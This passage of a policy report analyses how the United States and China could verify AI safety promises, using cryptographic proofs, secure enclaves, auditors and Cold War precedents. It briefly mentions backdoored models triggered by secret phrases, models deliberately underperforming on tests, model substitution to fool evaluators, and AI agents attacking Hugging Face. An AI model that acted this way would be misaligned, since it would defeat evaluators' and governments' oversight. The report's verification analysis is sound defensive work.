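| Heavier duties for the leader | A lighter burden while it catches up | China would have to present itself as behind |
| Access to chips | More computing power | Washington could withdraw it, and it would shrink the American lead |
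| A multilateral forum | More partners and more influence over the rules | The United States may stay away |

Shared safety methods would probably help most with accidents, because both countries could use them and neither would have to reveal its models' scores. The two countries could exchange them in Xiao's technical working group. China could offer its regulatory experience in return, though Washington would still resist sharing methods that developers could learn from as well as testers.

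#### Differentiated duties

Climate law offers a model for treating unequal parties differently. The 1992 United Nations climate convention established the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty to protect the climate but developed countries should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries but none for China. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made the formal rules more equal by requiring every party to submit a plan, but let each choose its own target. However, these plans are public, unlike the results of a private AI test.

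China makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Its white paper assigns "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament to the countries with the largest arsenals. In 2020, Fu Cong said that China would join American and Russian arms talks only if the United States agreed to cut its arsenal to about China's level. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*, Beijing has used this idea to avoid serious arms-control talks. American negotiators would probably suspect the same motive in AI talks.

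An AI agreement could require each state to use 1 per cent of its AI computing capacity for safety tests. Based on the two countries' shares of the capacity added since 2022, the United States would use roughly seven times as much capacity for these tests as the other state. The agreement could also require the state with more capacity to publish its testing methods first.

The analogy with climate change is weak. Industrialised countries had been emitting carbon dioxide for more than a century, and much of it was still in the atmosphere, so there was a case for asking them to do more. The danger from an AI model, by contrast, depends mainly on what it can do now and who can use it, so a Chinese model that can help make a pathogen needs a thorough test even if an American laboratory built a similar one first.

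Asking for lighter duties would also conflict with China's wish for equal standing, because China would have to argue that it was behind. Cai writes that China has its own advantages "instead of playing catch-up", and the foreign ministry speaks of two leading AI powers. Basing the duties on a model's abilities would avoid this conflict, because both states would have the same rule and the leader would usually become subject to its heavier requirements first.

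#### Chips and a wider forum

China has already tried to discuss chips in talks on AI safety. In Geneva in 2024, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Chips would do more than any testing procedure to help China catch up. But a sale that depended on Chinese safety measures would be another conditional approval, and Washington could stop deliveries if it disliked the results. China would rely on American goodwill for the equipment it needed to compete. According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, so Beijing has some reason to wait for its own industry.

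A multilateral forum would give China more influence over definitions. In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) presented as an alternative to joining a Western-led slowdown. Cai also wants roles for the United Nations and for groups such as BRICS, so that developing countries help make the rules. Their votes could stop American methods from becoming the standard by default.

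The United States has rejected global governance of AI, and Xiao notes that some in Washington see the new organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. If the United States stayed out, the forum could write rules that China liked but that didn't apply to the companies whose accidents China has most reason to fear. China could take testing methods and definitions to the wider forum while keeping incident warnings in its channel with Washington, since warnings about American models have to come from there.

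## Can either side tell whether the other keeps its promise?

If the United States and China make promises to each other about AI, each will want to know whether the other is keeping them, a problem arms-control negotiators have long faced. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal can work only if monitoring is likely enough to reveal cheating and the information it provides does not shift the military balance much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. No deal can work if cheating can be detected only through monitoring that gives away too much of this kind of information.

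They find this trade-off in three periods. In their account, Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, and spies could reliably monitor their construction. During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself. Although these are only three arms races, they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

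Coe and Vaynman call a deal without inspections "closed", because each side relies on its own spies and satellites. If future gains count as much as present ones, their condition for a closed deal to hold is roughly:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that spies notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the two states' combined gain from the deal. G is the cheat's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the deal holds when τ is at least 22 per cent. If G is only 5, cheating costs more than it is worth on average, so the deal holds without any spies.

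Skipping a safety test is usually more like the example with the small prize, because a government has its own reasons to test. Secretly breaking a promise to slow down could bring a much larger prize. The model's assumption that everyone learns immediately when secret arming succeeds fits AI badly, because a state that skipped its tests might never be found out.

The trade-off also differs between the three duties.

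| Duty | Evidence that would settle whether a state complied | What the evidence would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | The test logs and the model itself | Unreleased models, their abilities and their weaknesses |
| Keep humans in charge of weapons | Operators' screens, decision times and how often they overrule the machine | How to overwhelm or deceive the weapon |
| Warn of incidents | Every developer's internal records | Almost everything the developers do |

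The trade-off between verification and security is worst for oversight of weapons, because an enemy who knew how long a crew takes to approve an interception could plan an attack that hits before the crew can respond. Whether a government has kept a promise to warn is hard to verify for a different reason, since inspectors would have to search everywhere to confirm that a silent government had nothing to report. But an accident that damages computers in the other country leaves evidence there, so a state would run some risk of being caught if it concealed the incidents its rival cares about most.

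### What each side can already see

If a clause required no disclosure, the United States would still be able to learn more about Chinese models than China could about American ones. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so American officials can test those models without asking anyone.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator can learn from a model's published weights. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers without using Z.ai's service, and finished its assessment on 8 July. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software. It also answered more of the sensitive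 biology questions than American models did.

Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards for GLM-5.2. It had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. An American agency can therefore check some Chinese claims and supply results that Chinese developers leave out.

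Evaluators can sometimes test a model before its developer releases the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned release of that model's weights, although the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests the British and American institutes could run. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

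The public sees less of CAISI's test results than the government does. CAISI has produced five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). In one, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the department about reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments.

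Even a thorough American test cannot show whether a Chinese company kept a promise to test. A model that helps people build cyberattacks may come from a company that never checked, or from one that tested it as promised and released it anyway. Testers may also miss problems in the weights they download. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a backdoor might change a model's behaviour only when the input contains a secret phrase.

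China is less able to assess what the best American models can do, because their weights are closed. Chinese testers must question them through the developer's service, which shows the developer their test questions in plain text (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The developer could also block the testers or answer with a different model. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), customers cannot reliably detect such a substitution from the text of the answers. The public versions also have safeguards that developers switched off for CAISI so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

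On the other hand, China can read a lot about how American companies test. Large American developers publish system cards, which report a new model's tests and their results. Google DeepMind (2025) has named outside firms that test its models, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. CAISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have described security improvements they made after government testing. Just Security states that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. This claim is too sweeping, given Shanghai AI Lab's work on extreme risks, but it fits the gaps in Z.ai's results.

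| Information | Which state sees more of the other | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What released models can do | United States | It can download most Chinese models and test them unobserved |
| How developers tested them | China | American developers publish more about their tests |
| Accidents inside laboratories | Probably China | American companies publish more about theirs |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Both states depend on leaks and spies |
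| Human control of weapons | China for the written rules, neither for the practice | The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons |

The United States is better placed to notice a dangerous Chinese model, while China is better placed to notice that an American company has stopped reporting its tests. The United States would lose most of its advantage if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, and China's would shrink if American companies published shorter system cards, which they could do at any time.

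Intelligence agencies fill some of the gaps. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page for CAISI under its new name, lists duties that include assessing adversaries' systems and coordinating with American intelligence agencies. But a safety test leaves few traces that a satellite could photograph, because it runs on the same chips and in the same buildings as ordinary commercial work. A spy inside a laboratory might learn whether testers had done their job. Closed deals suited battleships and might suit data centres, but they are much less suitable for safety tests.

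### Could a delegation fake its expertise?

Expert talks could be an easier way to get evidence, if Sheehan is right that they show whether the other side has worked on a risk. His claim is plausible, but he offers no test of it, and the value of the talks depends on how easily a delegation could pretend to have done that work.

American openness about AI testing makes it easier for either side to give a false impression of its own testing. A Chinese team could study published system cards for a few weeks and then talk fluently about biological tests that no Chinese company had run. An American team could describe Anthropic's tests in detail and let its listeners assume that every American company runs the same tests.

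Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Chinese have done the testing. If real testers give a convincing account 90 per cent of the time and bluffers do so 30 per cent of the time, a convincing account raises the official's confidence to 75 per cent. If coaching lets bluffers succeed 60 per cent of the time, the official's confidence rises only to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the conversation is useful mainly when bluffing is difficult.

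Questions about failed tests and later changes are harder to prepare for. Both delegations could also spend a day looking for dangerous behaviour in a small open-weight model that neither had seen before. That would show how skilled each team is without revealing anything about either country's own models, though it would expose some of each team's techniques.

Talks can also make an expert seem ignorant, since someone under orders to protect classified work may have to answer vaguely. American officials may have this problem more often when the subject is cyberattacks, because their government's benchmark is secret. Even good answers from an expert cannot show that every company in the country tests its models.

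### Confirming a test without revealing the result

Two governments that wanted firmer evidence could gradually disclose more to each other. The easiest step is to share testing methods, as the United States and nine other governments already do through an international network on AI measurement, according to Just Security. A detailed method shows that a state knows how to test, but not that it tested a particular model.

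#### Fingerprints and repeated tests

A state could use hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file, to confirm that a test took place. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. Before each release, the state would publish one hash of the model's weights and another of the test report. If an accident led to a dispute a year later, the first state could produce the report, and the other could check that nobody had rewritten it.

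The technology is ready, and publishing hashes would mainly reveal how often new models appear. But a hash proves only that a file existed on a certain date, and the file could be blank. Hashes would also work unequally, because anyone could download a Chinese open-weight model and check it against the published hash, while China could not do this with a closed American model.

The same inequality affects partial re-running, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests as a way to check a developer's self-reported evaluation. A verifier would repeat part of the evaluation and see whether the results match. CAISI did something similar with GLM-5.2 when it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests. A Chinese agency would need an American company's permission to do the same with unreleased weights.

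#### National auditors

Each state could instead accredit auditors at home, who would see the test reports and tell the other state only whether a developer had followed the agreed procedure. This would reveal little to the other state and require no new technology, but each state would have to trust auditors whom the other had chosen and could dismiss.

Both governments might accept an auditor from a third country to re-examine a sample of reports. If a fifth of the reports were bogus and the auditor checked ten at random, it would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one bogus report (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The third country would learn the findings in those ten reports, so the two rivals would have to trust it with secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes stronger audits as part of a scale of four levels of assurance. The highest level includes short-notice inspections,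 destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the researchers who devised the scale do not think it is feasible yet.

#### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a hash of all the software running inside. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down.

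Two governments could agree that the enclave would release only a signed statement that a certain test had run in full on a certain model, rather than a score. This would confirm the procedure and keep the findings private, as procedural reciprocity requires.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype that tied together the hashes of a model, a test and its result, so that users could later check that they were talking to the model that had taken the test. The prototype's enclave produced only about 1.8 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The model was also small, and the researchers had to compress it.

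The technique has since improved a great deal. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's closed, frontier-class model using another organisation's secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were AVERI, an American research institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. They could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The newer system slows computation by less than 5 per cent, and Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

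The pilot would not yet satisfy two hostile governments. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that ran the model, a limit AVERI accepted. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the chip's signature. The model ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. CAISI, which is also working on the problem, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the pilot (CAISI).

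The deeper difficulty for China is that the leading enclaves come from American companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Chinese officials would worry that the manufacturer could help the computer's operator cheat, which would defeat the guarantee. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. The United States and China could each supply a chip, but the model and the questions would then have to enter both machines, and a flaw in either one could leak them. This is the trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid the problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster. The recording gives raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still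 need other methods to judge compliance.

#### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof does not require trust in any chip maker. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights, then a proof that a model with those weights gave a given answer to a given question. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, did this for a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost 6.4 cents, and an ordinary processor core could check the proof in 19 seconds.

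At those rates, a test with 1,000 sequences of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. Tests of hacking ability are far longer. One that Kimi K3 took, a simulated network attack, allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Proving that many tokens on the same chip would take at least 26 days, even for this model, which is much smaller than Kimi K3.

Each Sable proof also exposes a little of the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal them. This is harmless for an open-weight model but unacceptable for a closed American one. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has worked on a 400-billion-parameter model, Solberg reports, but by default each proof checks only one token. Both systems prove the behaviour of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time, so a developer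 could prove a test result for a model slightly different from the one it sells. Song avoids the simplified version by checking random samples of the real computation. The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is wrong, though stricter settings are possible with more computation.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaks | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
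| Shared methods | A state knows how to test | Expertise, some of it useful to developers | In use among some governments |
| Published hashes | A model and a report existed on a certain date | How often new models appear | Ready |
| National auditors | Someone other than the developer checked | Little to the rival, much to the auditor | Possible now, if the rival trusts them |
| Secure enclave | A stated test ran on a stated model | Only the agreed output, if the hardware is sound | Tried on one small closed model |
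| Cryptographic proof | A stated model gave stated answers | The weights over time with Sable, but not with FlashProve | Research prototypes |

Even with perfect proof of a test result, the test could have been easy or half-hearted, or the model could have deliberately underperformed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that the science of evaluation will need substantial progress before states can use tests to give each other strong guarantees.

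### The inspections in a draft treaty

Another gap in all these methods is that they cover only the models a state chooses to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that testing public models would miss large secret deployments, such as systems for cyberattacks or unsafe research. Inspectors would have to monitor chips to find those deployments.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The Trump administration uses the word more broadly. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval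 and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The treaty would allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, monitor power consumption, interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and restrict some research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes many people and cannot monitor a site continuously.

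Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. They accept this because they think the alternative could be human extinction. The inspections they propose are intrusive partly because a secret project could give the cheating side an enormous advantage. In the earlier example of a closed deal, raising the prize for cheating from 40 to 100 raises the necessary chance of detection from 22 to 89 per cent.

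A duty to test models before public release needs far less monitoring, because the other state can see each release and so knows which model should have been tested. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face gives the two governments reason to extend the duty to models that companies use only internally, but each would then need a way to find models that the other had not declared. This is a milder version of the treaty's problem, and solving it would probably require some of the treaty's inspections.

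## How have equal procedures between unequal powers worked before?

Since the early Cold War, the United States has repeatedly exchanged identical promises with weaker rivals, usually without gaining any right to inspect those rivals. Most of these agreements were confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading or accident without limiting what either side may possess. The table compares eight cases on the same five questions. The last, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, has many members.

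| Agreement | How unequal were the parties? | What was symmetric? | What did they disclose? | Did they keep it? | Who was dissatisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | US had nearly seven times as many nuclear warheads | Each ran its own end | Whatever a leader chose to send | Yes | American critics of talks with Moscow |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | US had about twice as many warheads | Own safeguards, plus warnings | Warnings only | Safeguards unknown, warnings doubtful | Soviet leaders, after an American false alarm |
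| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Roughly equal navies | Rules for ships and aircraft | Details of encounters, in private | Mostly | Soviet negotiators, who wanted fixed distances |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | US navy much stronger | Yearly meetings | Views and complaints, in private | Meetings mostly held | Both |
| Pledge not to target missiles (1998) | US had thousands of warheads, China a few hundred at most | Each aimed its missiles elsewhere | Nothing | Neither could tell | China, which wanted a broader pledge |
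| US–China hotlines (1998, 2008) | US forces much stronger | The same way to request a call | Whatever the callers said | Routine calls yes, crisis calls rarely | United States |
| Promise on commercial hacking (2015) | US companies had more secrets to steal | The same ban | Answers to requests for help | Partly, for a time | United States |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | From large nuclear industries to none | Own safety rules and regular reports | Reports to the other members | Reports mostly, safety unevenly | Members who wanted stricter rules |

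### The 1963 hotline

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads, by its own declassified figures, and the Soviet Union had a little over 4,000, by the usual estimate. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, the Soviet embassy in Washington had sent its messages home by telegraph. Ruhl quotes the ambassador recalling that he prayed the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office.

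The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) created a direct link "for use in time of emergency" and gave the two governments matching duties. Each handled the arrangements on its own territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The link carried text instead of speech, and each side wrote in its own language. Officials encrypted the messages with a commercial Norwegian machine, so neither government had to reveal its codes to the other. The two governments also didn't have to disclose anything about their weapons.

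Freeman and McFarland report that both sides kept the agreement and used the hotline dozens of times, including during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The main complaint came from American critics. The Republican Party's 1964 platform objected that the government had opened a hotline with an enemy before opening one with a friend.

The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but this made little difference to the hotline agreement. The Soviet Union could already destroy American cities, so both governments had reason to fear what Kennedy (1963) called war "by accident or miscalculation". The hotline suggests that a trailing state can accept an equal procedure even when it is far weaker, provided it is strong enough to give the leading state reason to fear war too.

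### The 1971 promise to prevent nuclear accidents

The closest precedent for a promise of private testing is the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during talks on limiting nuclear arms. Article 1 of the U.S. State Department's text, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), commits each side "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.

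The words "as it deems necessary" let each state decide what its promise requires. Article 1 sets no standard for locks, codes or the vetting of crews, and neither side has to describe its safeguards to the other. A government that judged its arrangements good enough could comply without changing them. Both governments badly wanted to prevent an accidental launch anyway, so it is impossible to say whether Article 1 improved any safeguards.

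The next three articles require warnings. Each side must notify the other of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction. The other side can usually see such a launch, so it would know if it hadn't been notified. Each side must also warn the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its warning systems or signs of interference with them. But these immediate warnings are required only if the event "could create a risk" of nuclear war, and usually only the state with the problem can judge that.

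Two false alarms showed how much this judgement matters. In November 1979, training data made an American warning computer show a massive Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the episode remained secret until the 1990s. It is not clear that either government committed a breach by staying silent. A fault in a state's own computer is arguably neither an unidentified object nor interference, and officials who quickly recognise a false alarm can say that it never created a risk of war. An AI incident channel that covered only "serious" incidents would give governments the same excuse for not reporting near misses.

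### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Two weeks earlier, Soviet warships had collided with an American destroyer. These accidents followed almost a decade of mock attacks and deliberate bumping, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012).

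The Soviet and American navies were more evenly matched than the other pairs in the table. The Soviet Union had the world's largest submarine fleet and 25 cruisers to the Americans' nine, while the United States had better technology and more aircraft carriers. Their 1972 agreement set the same specific rules for both. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid hindering ships that were launching aircraft. Crews could not simulate attacks, shine lights on the bridge of a passing ship or perform aerobatics over it.

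Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973, the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. The annual figures are less conclusive than they look, because Pedrozo does not define an incident and relations between the two countries were generally improving.

The events of 1983, a much worse year, are better evidence that the agreement itself worked. In September, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed procedure and the harassment stopped, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Compliance was never perfect, however, and Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

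An article from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes much of the success to private yearly reviews. American officers stamped the documents they brought "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The reviews continued through the 1980s, with one six-month delay, even when the two countries had suspended all other military contacts.

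The reviews exposed few secrets because both crews had already seen the encounter under discussion. Soviet negotiators had wanted the agreement to specify minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, and the text promised only further study.

### The 1998 consultations on safety at sea

The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in January 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. They also left out most of what had made the earlier agreement useful. *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) requires each side to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations between their forces. It provides for yearly meetings, expert groups and, if both sides want them, special meetings. The details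 stay private, and either side can leave with three months' notice.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes this as an agreement "to talk about talking". The agreement contained no procedure for communicating in a crisis and no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave when they met.

The 1998 U.S.-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement faced its first severe test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot disappeared at sea, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting on the collision until September. They held their third annual meeting in April 2002, and the American delegation toured a Chinese naval ship. The U.S. State Department (2002) described the meeting's atmosphere as "professional and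 cooperative".

The agreement thus kept officers talking but did not settle their dispute. The United States believes it has the right to carry out surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and China objects. At a 2010 meeting under the agreement, American officers complained of dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese side denied that a collision could be an accident and said American operations would be to blame for any risk. There was no full meeting in 2011.

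In 2014 the two defence ministries adopted rules of behaviour that borrowed heavily from the American–Soviet ones, including a ban on simulated attacks. Confrontations continued, which suggests that weak wording had not been the main problem. According to the Naval Institute article, publicity has also replaced the quiet reviews. An admiral is unlikely to admit a pilot's mistake when each side posts videos of the other's misconduct.

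A promise between two navies would also not have bound civilians. Pedrozo writes that civilian Chinese agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and that fishing boats and cargo ships joined in.

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, also objected that an Incidents at Sea agreement with China would have forced the US Navy to treat China's as an equal, "something which it clearly is not". He thought the added prestige might have helped the Chinese navy get a larger budget. At the time, the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since built more warships than the United States, so refusing it equal status did not stop its navy from growing.

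Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 consultations as a template for their proposed AI dialogue. The record supports their claim that the two governments can sustain such meetings, but gives less reason to expect the meetings to change either side's behavior.

### The pledge not to aim missiles at each other

In June 1998, Presidents Clinton and Jiang announced in Beijing that the United States and China would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The United States had more than 10,000 warheads, and China had a few hundred at most. Clinton said the pledge would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. He also wanted to show trust after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

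Neither the United States nor China could check the other's missiles, and their pledge not to target each other did not provide for verification. Critics also pointed out that crews could restore the targets within minutes (Diamond, *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*). Ten days after the announcement, a Pentagon spokesman said officials had not yet worked out any details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994 (Federation of American Scientists, *Mutual Detargeting News*). The United States could therefore keep its promise without changing anything.

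An earlier attempt at the pledge failed in 1997 because Beijing insisted on linking it to a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1998). Washington rejected no-first-use promises as meaningless and impossible to verify, though the pledge it later signed had much the same defects. Jiang settled for restating China's own no-first-use policy at the news conference.

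The pledge probably did a little good as a gesture, and it may have made an accidental launch less dangerous, since a missile without a target is less likely to hit a city. But Clinton's claim was far too strong. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would have a similar weakness if an operator could switch from human approval to automatic fire in seconds, because even an honest inspection would show only that day's setting.

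### The hotlines that China often does not answer

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. China accepted the defence link only after years of American persuasion.

The 48 hours' notice that critics of the defence link often mention is required only for ordinary calls, according to an annex to a 2014 memorandum on military notifications published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. In a crisis, either side may ask for a call without notice and propose a substitute if the right official is unavailable. The recipient should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". The mechanism is also voluntary, so an official could promptly refuse to talk during a crisis and still comply with the procedure.

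The next table lists the best-known attempts to make contact. Most of the record comes from Freeman and McFarland. The 2009 account comes from *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days |
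| 2001 | The EP-3 collision | China's foreign ministry did not answer the American ambassador for 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone "just rang", and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them, and neither side seems to have used the defence link |
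| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | The Speaker of the House visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the call |

Pacific Forum (2022) puts the 2001 delay at 24 hours, while The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes an expert who said that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. In both accounts, the White House could not get a conversation over the leaders' hotline when it wanted one.

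The equipment on the US-China defence link generally worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back when their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen". Regular test calls on an AI incident line could give a similarly misleading impression of readiness.

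Part of the explanation is organisational. Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese officials below the top level have little authority to speak for the government and could face accusations of foreign influence if they dealt directly with Americans. Senior leaders may need days to agree on a response. They suggest that a text message could help because a junior official could acknowledge it without discussing it. But organisation cannot explain every silence, since Milley got through under the same system in 2020.

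### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland summarise Chinese leaders' more fundamental objection to a hotline with the United States as "seatbelts for speeders". A driver who feels safe in a seatbelt may go faster, and a reliable hotline could likewise encourage American forces to operate closer to China, because an accident would be less likely to lead to war. The hotline would also make those operations look legitimate, as though the two governments had agreed that the only problem was how to manage them safely.

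Suppose American aircraft fly 1,000 missions a year near China's coast, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fight. On average, that would mean one fight every ten years. A hotline that halved the chance for each mission would reduce this to one every twenty years. But if the United States felt safe enough to double its missions, the average would return to one every ten years, and China would face 2,000 unwelcome missions a year instead of 1,000.

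The Chinese defence ministry has made a similar complaint publicly. Its spokesman said in 2021 that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while building up its forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Inequality strengthens the complaint. American aircraft and ships patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones patrol near California, so a procedure that makes such patrols safer mostly benefits the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the American and Soviet militaries were balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and so less free to be open when negotiating crisis mechanisms.

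The Soviet Union accepted the 1963 hotline when it had far fewer warheads than the United States, which counts against Hu's argument. A trailing state can evidently find a hotline useful. Perhaps the more important difference is that Washington and Moscow both feared a sudden nuclear attack. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China gives building up and concealing its ability to retaliate priority over reassurance.

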